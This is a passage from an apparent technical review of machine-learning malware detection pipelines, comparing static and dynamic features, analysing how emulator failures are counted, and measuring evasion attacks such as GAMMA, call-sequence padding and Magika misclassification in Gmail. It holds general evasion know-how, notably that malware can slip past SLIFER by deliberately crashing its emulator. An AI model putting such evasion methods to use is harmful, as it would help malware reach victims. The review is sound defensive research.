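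Trizna argues that emulator reports are nevertheless as good as sandbox reports, because they contained 2,822 different functions, compared with 60 to 314 in each of four earlier data sets. This argument is fairly weak, mainly because variety across a collection does not show that the record of any one program is complete. Trizna's collection was also much larger, which by itself produces more variety, and by Trizna's own account one of the four earlier sets came from an emulator too.

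Neither study ran a direct test, which would compare a program's recorded behaviour with what it does on a victim's computer. Trizna's data included file paths from customers' machines, but the behaviour was recorded in the emulator.

### What a run leaves out

Every sandbox run has a time limit. Dambra and colleagues chose five minutes because Kuechler and colleagues had found that malware executes little new code after the first two minutes. With the average slowdown in their sandbox, two minutes of normal activity take four and a half minutes, which is within the limit. At the highest slowdown they measured, the same activity works out to just over six minutes, which exceeds it. Some malware also waits before it acts, and may wait longer than any practical limit.

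Most programs contain many branches, and one run follows only one path through them. If a program encrypts files only after its server sends a key, and that server is offline, the run shows only a failed connection. Running the program several times under different conditions would cover more branches, but each run takes more time.

Malware that recognises a sandbox may stay inactive, delay its harmful actions or do something innocent instead. Dambra and colleagues cite measurements that between 40% and 80% of modern malware uses at least one such technique. Their sandbox countered the common ones, and a tool that tests for signs of analysis did not detect it. That makes their records better than average, though some malware may still have recognised the sandbox using techniques that the tool did not include.

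Many sandboxes also cannot handle programs that need a person to click through windows. Dambra and colleagues therefore left out installers. They also left out 64-bit programs, which their monitoring software did not support, and Trizna likewise collected only 32-bit programs. When Dambra and colleagues gathered their samples in 2021 and 2022, 64-bit executables made up 3.9% of the malicious PE files arriving at VirusTotal, so leaving them out mattered little then, but it matters more if malware has since moved to 64-bit.

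### When the same file gets different scores

A static model gives the same score each time it reads the same file, but a dynamic model's score can vary because the file can behave differently from one run to the next. The causes include the state of the machine, the network, the order in which Windows schedules tasks, and random choices in the program.

Emulation can have this problem too, even though the emulator controls everything that the program encounters. When Ponte and colleagues examined SLIFER's results, they found malware samples whose Nebula score changed when they emulated the same file several times in a single Speakeasy session. Some of these samples called functions whose return values vary from run to run, such as the one that returns the current time. Another function returns the program's own file name, which Speakeasy had probably replaced with the file's hash, a fingerprint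 computed from its content. Changing a single unused byte changes the hash, so an altered sample can produce a different report even if it behaves as before. Ponte and colleagues looked closely at only a few samples, so they can't say how common this is.

When a dynamic model's verdict on the same file varies between runs, tests that compare a sample before and after an attack are harder to interpret. For example, a model might flag each of 100 malware samples in nine runs out of ten. It would flag about 90 of them in a first round. If a researcher then reran those 90 unchanged, the model would miss about nine. If the researcher had instead altered the files between rounds in a way that had no effect on detection, those nine misses would look like successful evasions, and the attack would appear to have a 10% success rate.

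The SLIFER results contain a likely case of such noise. Ponte and colleagues appended harmless content to 469 malware samples to get them past the EMBER tree. With its recalibrated threshold, Nebula flagged 52% of the originals and 54% of the altered versions. The attack was meant to evade detection, and the increase is only about nine samples. Two of the 469 samples also crashed the emulator before the change but not after it. In a similar experiment that added new sections, this happened to five of 388 samples. Running the unaltered files twice, as Ling and colleagues did for MalGuise, measures this variation.

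### Whether behaviour improves detection

Dambra and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of static and dynamic features. Their main collection holds 100 malware samples from each of 670 families, or groups of related malware. The 16,611 harmless programs came from a fresh Windows installation and from Chocolatey, a moderated package collection. They trained random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote on each program, with static features, dynamic features or both. Each of five training rounds used all the harmless programs and an equal number of malware samples, spread evenly over the families. In each round, they repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth.

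| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 | Families with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 242 |
| Dynamic | 96.2% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 465 |
| Both | 96.3% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 450 |

(For dynamic features, Dambra and colleagues give a precision of 94.5% in one place and 96.2% in another. Only the second is consistent with the F1 score.)

Static features did better overall, and adding dynamic features to them lowered F1 by about one point. But the dynamic model classified almost twice as many families without error as the static model did. In each of its ten worst families it missed every sample, while the static model caught 40% of samples in its worst family. Dynamic features caught 94% of viruses, which insert their code into harmless programs and so produce files that vary widely, while static features caught 89%. For spyware, dynamic features caught 83% and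 static features 97%.

The combined model scored lower despite having more information, and Dambra and colleagues suggest that its roughly 120,000 features brought in noise. Its trees did use the dynamic features, which account for about 30% of total feature importance, a measure of how much each feature contributes to the trees' decisions (arithmetic).

On malware alone, however, the combined model caught more than the static one in all 13 classes, from adware to worms, with an average detection rate of 99.1% against 96.7%. Dambra and colleagues attribute the difference from the overall figures to mistakes on harmless programs, which only the overall figures include. If they are right, the combined model detected more malware but also raised more false alarms, which does not fit well with its slightly higher precision. Comparing the models at the same false-alarm rate would have settled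 the matter.

Dambra and colleagues discarded malware that showed no behaviour in the sandbox and extracted dynamic features only from samples that had called at least 50 Windows functions. A deployed detector also has to give a verdict on inactive samples, so the dynamic model would probably perform worse in use than it did in their tests. Among the remaining reports, in more than half of the families, an average of 77% of samples lacked some of the values for files, registry, services or processes, which Dambra and colleagues filled in with placeholders. Families with more gaps tended to be harder to tell apart from other families (a correlation of −0.43). The link was weak and not statistically significant for separating malware from harmless programs.

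Trizna reached a more favourable conclusion about combining sources. Quo Vadis has three networks. The static network takes EMBER features, the emulation network takes the sequence of function calls, and the file-path network takes the path where the file was stored on a customer's computer. Each passes 128 numbers to a model that produces the final score. Trizna trained the system on most of a collection of about 99,000 files and tested it on 27,500 files collected three months later. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the static network caught 56.9% of the malware, the emulation network 33.9%, the file-path network 33.3%, and the three combined 86.3%.

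At an even stricter setting, which Trizna describes as one false alarm in 100,000, the emulation network alone caught 10.2% of the malware and the file-path network alone caught 33.3%, but together they caught 77.4%. A function sequence that is common in legitimate software may be suspicious in a program that runs from an unusual folder, and the combined model can learn such pairings. However, the test contained only 10,000 harmless programs, so it can't measure a rate as low as one in 100,000. Even with no false alarms among 10,000 programs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000 (own calculation).

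Several differences help explain why the two studies disagree. Quo Vadis also uses the file path, which is unavailable to a detector that receives only the file, and its 29-point gain at a 0.1% false-alarm rate was measured with all three sources of information combined. Trizna reports that adding emulation alone to the static network also helped. At the same false-alarm rate, the static network had missed 43% of the malware, which left far more room for improvement than the static model of Dambra and colleagues did. Trizna's test files were also newer than the training files, while the main test of Dambra and colleagues used the same families for training and testing.

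Dambra and colleagues also tested their models on malware from outside the training families. One collection holds 18,000 samples from 1,500 other families, and the other holds 16,500 samples to which antivirus products had given only generic names. These are the detection rates after training on equal numbers of samples per family and after training on very unequal numbers:

| Features | Equal training, new families | Equal training, generic names | Unequal training, new families | Unequal training, generic names |
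|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 81.5% | 94.3% | 65.3% | 81.0% |
| Dynamic | 89.8% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 32.8% |
| Both | 90.8% | 98.5% | 63.7% | 75.8% |

When the malware families in the training set were equal in size, the combined model did best on both collections and beat the static model by nine points on new families. This agrees with Trizna's result. The combined model fell behind the static one when family sizes were uneven. That training set was also smaller and had more than three harmless programs for each malware sample, so the uneven family sizes may not be the only cause. These tests contained no harmless programs, so they don't measure false alarms.

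Dynamic information therefore seems most useful when the malware is unlike the training data or the static model is unsure, provided the training data is broad enough. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters most.

In a sequential pipeline, the dynamic stage can add less, because it receives only programs that every earlier stage has let through. When Ponte and colleagues added Nebula to the rest of SLIFER and counted crashes as harmless, detection stayed at 94% on the older collection and rose from 88% to 89% on the newer one. False alarms rose from 2.5% to 4.1% on the older collection and from 5.8% to 6.4% on the newer one. Most of the benefit came from keyloggers, malware that records what a user types. SLIFER caught 43% of them without Nebula and 52% with it.

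### What it costs to run every program

Ponte and colleagues also timed SLIFER and its parts. The figures below are average seconds per program, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Detector | Malware | Harmless programs |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0.03 (0.07) | 0.07 (0.18) |
| MalConv | 0.009 (0.020) | 0.007 (0.003) |
| EMBER tree | 0.15 (0.40) | 0.22 (0.64) |
| Nebula, with emulation | 2.4 (16) | 3.0 (14) |
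| Quo Vadis | 2.2 (8.0) | 6.0 (18) |
| All of SLIFER | 0.20 (1.1) | 6.3 (19) |

On malware, SLIFER takes a twelfth of Nebula's time because a fast stage usually flags the file before the slower ones run. Harmless programs go through every stage, so stopping early saves no time on them.

An ordinary computer receives mostly harmless programs. If they make up 99% of the traffic, SLIFER's average time per program is

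0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 6.3 ≈ 6.2 seconds,

while Nebula alone would take about 3.0 seconds (arithmetic). The pipeline is faster than Nebula only if malware makes up more than 60% of the files (arithmetic). Malware made up 64% of SLIFER's newer test collection, so the pipeline looks efficient there, but hardly any real user has traffic like that.

The 6.3-second average for the whole pipeline is puzzling, because the averages for the four stages add up to only 3.3 seconds on harmless programs. Ponte and colleagues do not explain the gap. The standard deviation is 19 seconds, three times the average, so many programs finish quickly while a few take very long, and those few can shift the average considerably. But even at 3.3 seconds, SLIFER would be no faster than Nebula alone on traffic that is 99% harmless, so early stopping saves little time there.

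In their study of OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds per program for extracting static features and 8.1 seconds for emulation, about 31 times as long. The static time is close to SLIFER's, but the emulation time is much longer than Nebula's 2.4 to 3.0 seconds, even though the OBELISK and Nebula studies both used Speakeasy on very similar workstations. Trizna's average, also with Speakeasy, is longer still at 12.2 seconds. Part of the difference may come from the choice of programs and from whether an average includes runs that crashed early. Any single emulation time is therefore a rough guide.

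Preparing the training data is slow too. At 8.1 seconds each, the 67,611 reports used to train OBELISK's dynamic model would take about 152 hours to produce one after another. In use, the standard version of OBELISK, which works like SLIFER, needed at least four seconds per program on average. Versions that cleared files they confidently judged harmless before emulation were about ten times faster, but clearing files early made them easier to attack.

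### Attacks on behavioural detectors

An attacker can also try to change what a dynamic model records. *Tarallo* presents an attack that alters malware so that its sequence of function calls looks harmless to the detector, while the program still does its damage. The attack only adds calls, because the malware needs the ones it already makes.

The researchers first tested the attack on recorded call sequences, without changing any programs. The target was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and the attacker had full access to it. When the added calls were limited to 20% of a sequence's length, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of 2,708 sequences from one malware collection and 98.2% of 2,000 from another. An earlier method by Rosenberg and colleagues succeeded on 64.9% and 57.0%, and adding calls at random succeeded on about 26%. On the first collection,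 the new attack needed an average of 27 extra calls, compared with 202 for the earlier method.

These are feature-space results. The researchers then altered actual programs, ran them again in a sandbox, and counted a run as a success only if the detector classified the new record as harmless. This is a harder test because the altered program may not behave as it did when the attacker recorded it. The attack had two versions, one that planned its additions from the longest of several recorded runs and one that took several runs into account together. These are the results for three of the conditions they tested:

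| Condition | Longest run only | Several runs together |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% extra calls, narrowest group of programs | 72 of 73 runs (99%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| At most 5% extra calls, all eligible programs | 249 of 416 (60%) | 629 of 723 (87%) |
| At most 120% extra calls, all eligible programs | 806 of 1,414 (57%) | 1,018 of 1,571 (65%) |

The paper's headline 99% comes from the first row. The table counts runs rather than programs, so if each program ran five times, as in the researchers' check on behaviour, 73 runs would represent only about 15 programs. The last row covers far more runs and better shows how the attack performs in general. Planning for several runs helped the attack considerably in the broader groups, which supports the researchers' view that attacks fail when planned around only one version of a program's behaviour.

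In the behaviour check, 89% of the altered samples passed, meaning that every call common to all runs of the original appeared in at least one run of the altered sample. The researchers regard 89% as a lower bound, since random variation can make a working sample fail. However, the test is lenient in one respect, because it ignores anything harmful that the original did in only some of its runs.

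The results apply to detectors that use sequences of function calls. They do not show how well the attack would work against Nebula, which also receives records of file, registry and network activity, or against a pipeline that first checks the altered file with signatures and static models.

Evaluations of pipelines rarely include such attacks. Ponte and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for leaving them out. Some attacks have no public code, and others exist only in feature space. Tarallo's code is public but relies on Cuckoo, a sandbox whose development ended in 2021. Static attacks, by contrast, are available in a maintained software library.

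Emulation time is another obstacle. Ponte and colleagues allowed their static attacks up to 500 queries for each of 700 malware samples. If each query required 8.1 seconds of emulation, one sample could take more than an hour, and the full set could take about 33 days for each of the 37 pipeline versions they had to test. They also argue that an attacker gains more by targeting the static stage, because the dynamic stage seldom stops malware that evades the static one. Still, they expect their robustness figures to be optimistic, since a real attacker could also try to fool the dynamic stage.

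## Programs that cannot be analysed and how they are counted

If Speakeasy crashes on setup.exe, Nebula has no report to score, but whoever submitted the file still needs an answer. An unanalysable sample is a program on which a stage fails and returns no score, and the error policy is the rule for handling such programs. A detector can label them harmless, label them malicious or pass them to another stage. A researcher evaluating the detector can also leave them out of the results. On SLIFER's newer collection, the choice of error policy changes Nebula's detection rate from 41% to 86%.

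One stage may fail to analyse a program that another stage can handle. For example, the EMBER tree cannot process some malformed files that MalConv can. When a stage fails, SLIFER passes the program to the next one, so it needs a final rule only for programs that reach the end with a failure and no alarm, which it labels harmless.

### Crashes and empty traces

Static analysis usually fails because something is wrong with the file. Dambra and colleagues discarded 122 malware samples for this reason. For 95 of them, the disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, produced no output, probably because the code was obfuscated. Another 26 had corrupted headers, and one had no entry point, the address where execution starts. They had processed at least 78,000 samples, so fewer than 0.2% failed.

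Emulation fails far more often, and Trizna found that invalid memory access was the main cause. Some crashes result from deliberate defences against analysis, but an ordinary program can also crash when it calls a function that Speakeasy does not support, so a crash alone is weak evidence of intent.

If the software discards runs that exceed the time limit, a slow program counts as a failure. If it keeps what it recorded before the limit, the program gets a score based on part of its behaviour.

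Unlike a crash, an empty or nearly empty trace still gets a score from the model. In Quo Vadis, for example, a program that calls three functions and stops is represented as three calls and 147 blanks. If malware gets a low score, it is classified as harmless and counted as an ordinary miss, and the results don't show that the run went wrong.

Researchers have to decide how much behaviour a run must show to be usable. Dambra and colleagues set a minimum of 50 function calls. Their filtering reduced the number of malware families, each with at least 100 samples, from 780 to 670, so excluding failed runs can remove whole families from a test.

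The training data for OBELISK also contained thin traces. Ponte and colleagues had 78,084 successful emulations but only 67,611 distinct reports. Some of the duplicates came from variants of the same malware, and others from limitations of the emulator. For example, if Speakeasy stops at the same early point in many unrelated programs, their reports may be identical, and no model can then use them to tell the programs apart.

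Failure rates can differ widely between studies even when the files are almost the same. Trizna obtained reports for 90,857 of 98,966 training and validation files, a failure rate of 8%. For OBELISK, Ponte and colleagues removed about 1,400 duplicates from these files, added about 2,600 Windows files, and counted 78,084 successes among 100,212, a failure rate of 22%. These changes are too small to explain the gap, so the two studies probably defined success differently.

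Failure rates can also change within months, so a vendor who plans for an earlier rate may badly underestimate later failures. Analysis failed for 37% of Trizna's test files (calculated), which were collected three months after the training files, a higher rate than for the training files. The mix of malware and harmless programs doesn't explain the rise, because malware made up a smaller share of the later files, and SLIFER's results show that the malware among them failed more often than the harmless programs.

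### How each policy changes the rates

Let t be the share of malware that a detector flags among the samples it can analyse, and let e be the share of all malware on which it fails. For harmless programs, let f be the false-alarm rate among those it can analyse, and g the share on which it fails. The reported rates are then as follows, with Nebula's results on SLIFER's newer collection alongside:

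| Error policy | Detection rate | Nebula | False-alarm rate | Nebula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude failures | t | about 75% | f | about 1% |
| Call failures harmless | t(1 − e) | 41% | f(1 − g) | 0.8% |
| Call failures malicious | t(1 − e) + e | 86% | f(1 − g) + g | 21% |

Ponte and colleagues published the last two rows, and the first row is calculated from them. The two detection rates differ by e, so e is 86% − 41% = 45%. Nebula could therefore analyse 55% of the malware, and dividing 41% by 55% gives t, about 75%. The same steps for harmless programs give g as about 20% and f as about 1%.

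There is a way to check that last figure. Ponte and colleagues set Nebula's threshold to give 1% false alarms on a curve that left out failures, which is the value the formula recovers. (They also used curves without failures to choose Nebula over a competing model called Neurlux. SLIFER's design therefore rests partly on the practice of discarding unanalysable samples, which the same paper criticises.)

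Changing the threshold cannot undo the effect of how failed analyses are counted. If failures count as harmless, Nebula can detect at most 55% of this malware, even with a threshold so low that it flags everything it can analyse. If failures count as malicious, its false-alarm rate cannot fall below about 20%, even with a threshold so high that the model flags nothing.

Excluding failures looks like the neutral choice, but it contains an assumption. Suppose that some fallback, such as a human analyst, flags a share a of the failed malware. The detection rate is then

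t(1 − e) + a × e.

Calling failures harmless sets a to 0, and calling them malicious sets it to 1. If a equals t, the formula reduces to t, the rate researchers report when they exclude failures. That rate is a correct estimate of performance on all malware only if the detector would have done as well on the failed files as on the rest.

SLIFER's results by malware type give a reason to doubt this. Labelling failures malicious instead of harmless raises the whole pipeline's detection rate from 83% to 99% for droppers (malware that installs other malware) and from 52% to 81% for keyloggers. For each of the other five types, it changes the rate by at most two percentage points. Failures are therefore concentrated in droppers and keyloggers, and SLIFER already detects keyloggers poorly.

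Excluding programs that cannot be analysed would hide most of SLIFER's weakness against droppers, because it flags nearly 99% (calculated) of the droppers for which it reaches a verdict. Its detection rate for keyloggers would rise from 52% to 73%.

### Whether most failures are harmless programs

Ponte and colleagues recommend calling failures harmless. Their reason is that most unanalysable samples are harmless programs, so this policy gives up a little detection and avoids many false alarms. Their published rates make it possible to test that reason. The table gives the share of each group whose label depends on the error policy, which is the difference between the rates under the two policies (arithmetic):

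| Detector | Older collection, malware | Older collection, harmless | Newer collection, malware | Newer collection, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER tree | about 1% | 12% | under 1% | 0.08% |
| Nebula | 38% | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Quo Vadis | 9% | 24% | 4% | 7% |
| All of SLIFER | 3% | 34% | 7% | 20% |

The reason holds for the EMBER tree on the older collection, where about 400 harmless programs but only about 50 malware samples could not be analysed. This is surprising because malware often breaks the rules of the file format.

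The opposite is true for Nebula alone. On the newer collection, the emulator failed on about 7,900 malware samples and 2,000 harmless programs, so about four in five failures were malware. Counting failures as harmless cuts the detection rate by more than half.

The same reason applies to the whole pipeline. Signatures, MalConv and the tree flag most of the malware that would have crashed the emulator, which reduces the share of malware affected from 45% to 7%. They flag few harmless programs, so the share of harmless programs affected stays at about 20%. About 1,200 malicious and 2,000 harmless programs end without a verdict.

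Ponte and colleagues also state that counting failures as harmless gives the best F1, which is true of SLIFER but not of Nebula. Counting failures as malicious instead lowers SLIFER's F1 from 93% to 91% on the newer collection and from 95% to 87% on the older one, but it raises Nebula's from 58% to 87% on the newer collection and from 37% to 64% on the older one.

Malware made up 64% of the newer collection, so that result does not make "malicious" the better label for Nebula's failures in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming files are malware and that Nebula's rates stay the same. With failures called harmless, it would catch 41 of the 100 and raise 77 false alarms. With failures called malicious, it would catch 86 but raise about 2,080 false alarms. F1 would be 38% under the first policy and 8% under the second, which reverses their ranking on the newer collection.

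With that traffic, about 2,000 of the programs that fail analysis are harmless and 45 are malware, because harmless programs are so much more common. The advice to label failures as harmless can therefore be sensible for a customer who cannot tolerate false alarms, even where the reason given for it does not fit the test data.

The SLIFER paper gives an overall error rate of 45% for Nebula on the newer collection, but this is probably the rate for malware alone. A failure rate of 45% on 17,500 malware samples and 20% on 10,000 harmless programs averages 36%, and Trizna's counts for the same collection give 37%. A later test in the SLIFER paper, on half of the files, also gives 36%. That test used a different threshold, but the threshold cannot affect whether the emulator crashes.

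The whole pipeline has a similar discrepancy, with a printed rate of 20% and an implied rate of about 12%. These discrepancies don't affect the shares in the table, which come from the detection and false-alarm rates.

Quo Vadis's lower failure rate, about 5% of files in the newer collection, is harder to explain. It also uses Speakeasy, and Ponte and colleagues attribute its failures to static feature extraction and emulation together, so it should fail at least as often as Nebula. Perhaps its software accepts partial reports that Nebula's rejects, in which case some files that crash Nebula would yield sparse traces in Quo Vadis.

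### Why OBELISK leaves failures out

Ponte, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli worked on both papers, but OBELISK uses a different policy. Ponte and colleagues excluded every program that failed during preprocessing from both training and testing. They explain that labelling failures as malicious would inflate false alarms, while labelling them as harmless would lower the detection rate, and either would distort the comparison between versions of the pipeline. They also write that a deployed system must always return a decision.

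These positions are compatible because the two studies address different questions. The SLIFER study examines what a detector should do with a file it cannot analyse. OBELISK compares 37 versions of a pipeline, and a researcher who wants to know which models and thresholds work best has some reason to exclude emulator crashes.

But removing the failed files in advance hides an advantage of several versions that clear some files before emulation. In these versions, the static model classifies about 80% of the test set without emulation, so they would run the emulator less often than the standard version and encounter fewer crashes.

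Excluding samples that the emulator cannot analyse also makes OBELISK's detection rates a less reliable guide to real use. One version catches about 96% of the remaining malware, with roughly 1% false alarms. If the emulator fails on 45% of the malware, as it did for SLIFER on nearly the same test samples, the detection rate over all malware could be anywhere from 53%, if OBELISK misses every excluded sample, to 98%, if it catches them all. The rate may be near the top of that range, because SLIFER's early stages caught most of the malware that would have crashed the emulator. This is only a guess, however, because OBELISK uses different signatures and a different static model.

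A paper can avoid the problem by publishing separate failure rates for malware and harmless programs. Readers can then calculate the result under whichever policy they prefer. The SLIFER tables allow this because they give every rate under both labels.

### What to do with a file that has no verdict

For a vendor, the choice comes down to how many files each policy affects. Applied to 10,000 files of which 100 are malware, SLIFER's rates on the newer collection give these numbers (arithmetic):

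| Outcome | Malware | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by some stage | 89 | 634 |
| Ended with a failure | 7 | 1,940 |
| Analysed and passed | 4 | 7,326 |

Labelling programs malicious when their analysis fails would catch seven more pieces of malware but cause 1,940 more false alarms, or about 277 for each extra piece caught. Few customers would accept that, which is the best argument for SLIFER's policy. The argument applies specifically to failures in emulation, SLIFER's dynamic stage. On the newer collection, SLIFER without this stage has a false-alarm rate of about 6% whichever label it gives to failures. With it, labelling failures malicious raises the rate to 26%.

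A stricter policy makes more sense where a missed infection would do serious harm and new programs are rare, as on a machine that controls industrial equipment. An allowlist would reduce the damage done by such a policy, because known harmless programs would skip the analysis and so could not fail it. OBELISK's allowlist works this way, but its 2,648 entries cover only files that come with Windows.

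Treating a failure as a clean result is a mistake, because the table also shows that a failed file is roughly six or seven times as likely to be malicious as one that SLIFER analysed and passed. Rounding in the published rates makes that ratio imprecise, but seven of the 1,947 failed files are malware, compared with four of the 7,330 passed files. Failures also account for more than half of the malware that SLIFER misses, so a more reliable emulator could help more than a better model.

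Sending these programs to human reviewers would make use of this difference without blocking thousands of legitimate programs. Ponte and colleagues note in the OBELISK paper that experts usually examine some samples by hand, mainly to identify new threats and harmless programs that the models handle badly. But SLIFER would send analysts almost a fifth of all incoming files, nearly all of them harmless, so they would need some way to choose which to examine.

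A vendor could first run the failed files in a full sandbox. At up to five minutes each, 1,947 files would take up to 162 hours on one virtual machine, so this too is practical only for a vendor with many machines or a short queue. Some files would also stay inactive in the sandbox and produce an empty trace instead of a crash.

The detector can also abstain, reporting that it has no verdict. This is the most honest answer, but it leaves the decision to a customer who probably knows less about the file than the vendor does. Ponte and colleagues reject abstention in production, where they say users must always get an answer. As a compromise, the vendor could hold the file temporarily if it can finish a slower analysis soon afterwards.

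Ponte and colleagues suggest two refinements for SLIFER but tested neither. One is a group of models that, like MalConv, always return a score, and that would decide if a later stage failed. Because MalConv has already let the file through by then, the group would have to add new evidence or use a lower threshold for failed files.

The other refinement is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to measure how far a model's scores can be trusted. It can label a file "harmless", "malicious" or, when the evidence is unclear, both, while keeping the share of wrong answers below a chosen limit. SLIFER could use it to clear files that an error-proof model confidently judges harmless, so that fewer files would reach the emulator and crash it. The limit holds only if new files resemble the labelled ones, and they may not, since emulation failures jumped from 8% to 37%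 within three months.

The most serious objection to calling failures harmless is that attackers can exploit them. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that a program can get past SLIFER by causing an error. The 7% of malware that ended with a failure in their test were ordinary samples, whose developers had probably never considered this particular pipeline. An attacker who knows the policy can cause a failure deliberately. For that attacker's files, e in the formula t(1 − e) approaches 1, so the detection rate approaches zero however well the model judges the programs it can analyse.

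## Why a model's robustness is not the pipeline's robustness

Most published attacks target a single model, and their results can overstate or understate how well a whole product resists attack. A version of setup.exe that fools the EMBER tree may still be caught because it matches a signature. A version that crashes the emulator can get past the SLIFER pipeline without fooling its Nebula model.

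### Two inferences and their missing premises

The pessimistic inference is that an attack evades a model, a product contains that model, and so the attack evades the product. It leaves out a premise, namely that no other part of the product flags the altered file. For a pipeline such as SLIFER, where one alarm is enough, the relation is

share that evades the pipeline = share that evades the model × share of those that every other stage also misses.

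The pessimistic inference assumes that the last share is 1. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt this. Real systems rarely rely on a single detector, and malware altered to evade one model often fails against another, whereas altered images tend to fool several. But the paper concludes that such malware will not evade a group of detectors, which amounts to assuming that the share is 0, when the share can only be measured by testing the whole system.

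A product can be vulnerable to an attack that its model withstands. For the product to withstand the attack too, it must pass the altered file to the model and act on the model's verdict, and its other parts must still detect the malware that the model misses. Suppose that a model flags 700 of 1,000 malware samples and signatures flag another 200. If an attack changes none of the model's verdicts but stops every signature from matching, the product's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%.

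A robust model doesn't help if it never receives the file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found such a weakness in Gmail. Gmail compares an attachment with signatures, then identifies its file type so that it can send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. A neural network called Magika does part of this sorting, and its developers did not design it to resist attacks. Nasr and colleagues got Magika to misidentify 90% of their test files in seven common formats by changing at most 13 bytes per file. Gmail can then send a misidentified file to the wrong scanner.

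With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through the whole system to an account of their own, and it arrived. They sent only one file, chosen because popular antivirus scanners missed it, and it had to get past several rule-based checks as well as Magika. The demonstration is therefore little evidence of how often such an attack would work. Google has since deployed a defended version of Magika. An attacker with large resources who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it 20% of the time.

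Commercial antivirus products can be much easier to evade than a standalone model. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malware files, using the types of change that Anderson and colleagues had used. They tested the results on MalConv, on a simpler model that looks for short byte sequences, and on four commercial antivirus products whose licences did not allow them to be named. Only 20 files got past MalConv and 3 past the simpler model, but between 130 and 783 got past each product.

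The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two models raised false alarms on 8 to 9% of harmless programs and the products on about 1 to 7%. A detector that flags more files overall is also more likely to keep flagging an altered one. False-alarm rates can't fully explain the difference, though, since the product that missed 783 altered files had a rate of 5.7%, not far below the models'. Fleshman and colleagues also switched off any cloud features that might upload their files, so they tested only part of each product, and their results may not hold for the full product that customers use.

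When Fleshman and colleagues packed malware with UPX, one product's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 60.8%, but another's rose from 91.9% to 95.2%. They suspect that the second product unpacks such files before scanning them. An unpacker contains no learned model, so a test of the product's models alone would not include its effect.

### What SLIFER's attack test measured

Ponte and colleagues measured the missing share for SLIFER. They took 1,000 malware samples from the newer collection, all of which the EMBER tree flagged, and altered them with GAMMA. GAMMA could draw on 75 harmless sections and make up to 100 queries per sample. The attacker knew that SLIFER contained the tree and attacked only it.

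By adding new sections, GAMMA got 388 of the samples past the tree. Ponte and colleagues then ran those 388 files through the whole pipeline, which flagged 86% of them, so about 54 passed. These numbers give three different rates (arithmetic):

| Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 388 of 1,000 | 39% | How often does the attack beat the tree? |
| 54 of 388 | 14% | When the tree fails, how often does everything else fail too? |
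| 54 of 1,000 | 5% | How often does the attack get malware that the tree used to catch past the whole pipeline? |

The last rate does not require testing the other 612 samples, because the tree still flags them and SLIFER therefore does too. Someone who judged SLIFER by its tree alone would expect about seven times as many successful evasions as the test produced.

None of the three figures is SLIFER's detection rate under attack. On the newer collection, the tree flags 75% of the malware and the whole pipeline flags 89%. Ponte and colleagues attacked only malware that the tree flags, so nobody knows how the attack would affect the detections that make up the other 14 points. SLIFER's overall rate would fall from 89% to about 85% if it kept all of those detections, and to about 71% if it lost them all (both rates are calculated, not measured).

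The 5% may also be less reassuring for a vendor than it seems, because an attacker can release only the 54 files out of 1,000 that work. In the OBELISK study, Ponte and colleagues argue that tests of separate parts can overestimate security partly because attackers can concentrate on the samples that get past every part.

About half of the 54 passed because SLIFER treats a file as harmless when its analysis fails. When failures are counted as malicious instead, the pipeline flags 93% of the 388 files, so about 27 of the 54 ended with a failure and no alarm. The attack probably did not cause these failures, since Nebula on its own could not analyse 35% of the original samples and 34% of the altered ones. Many of the originals would have crashed the emulator too, but SLIFER never ran them there because the tree or an earlier stage had already raised an alarm. Once the attack removed that alarm,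 the altered files reached the emulator, and SLIFER labelled the ones that crashed it harmless.

SLIFER's 86% is probably optimistic. The GAMMA attack included no attempt to avoid the signatures or change the program's behaviour, and an attacker who did either would presumably get more files through.

### Why added content sets off some rules and silences others

Signatures affected the result in two opposite ways. Twenty samples that had matched no rule before the attack matched one afterwards, so the attack gave away malware that the signatures would otherwise have missed. Ponte and colleagues examined a few of the rules responsible and found three general reasons:

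- **Repetition.** Some standard text appears once in an ordinary program. When GAMMA adds sections from several programs, the text appears many times, which a rule may treat as suspicious.
- **Shared tools.** Some harmless programs contain traces of scripting or code-protection tools that malware developers also like to use. A rule that looks for those traces will match malware that has borrowed them.
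- **Bad sources.** At least one program in the harmless collection may really have been malware, in which case GAMMA was trying to disguise malicious files with malicious content.

The SLIFER paper emphasizes these traces most, but judging from its figures, they seem to account for the smaller part of what signatures contribute. Without signatures, the pipeline would flag only 71% of the 388 altered files instead of 86%, a difference of about 58 files. At most 20 of those can be new matches. The other 38 or more must have matched a rule before the attack and still matched it afterward.

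This is expected of an attack that only adds content, because any string a rule looks for in the original malware is still there afterwards. This kind of protection is likely to carry over to other such attacks, whereas the new matches depend on which harmless programs the attacker used.

Rules can also stop matching. Many have an upper limit on file size to help prevent false alarms on large legitimate programs. Added content can push malware over that limit, so the rule no longer applies even though the suspicious string is still in the file. When Ponte and colleagues appended content to the end of files instead of adding sections, two samples that had matched a rule before the attack no longer matched any. Appending did not make any file match a new rule.

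Two files out of several hundred is a small loss, but GAMMA was not designed to cause it. Its size penalty even discourages the large additions that would switch off more rules. A test of the models alone would miss this effect and overstate the product's robustness.

### Whether signatures matter more than dynamic analysis

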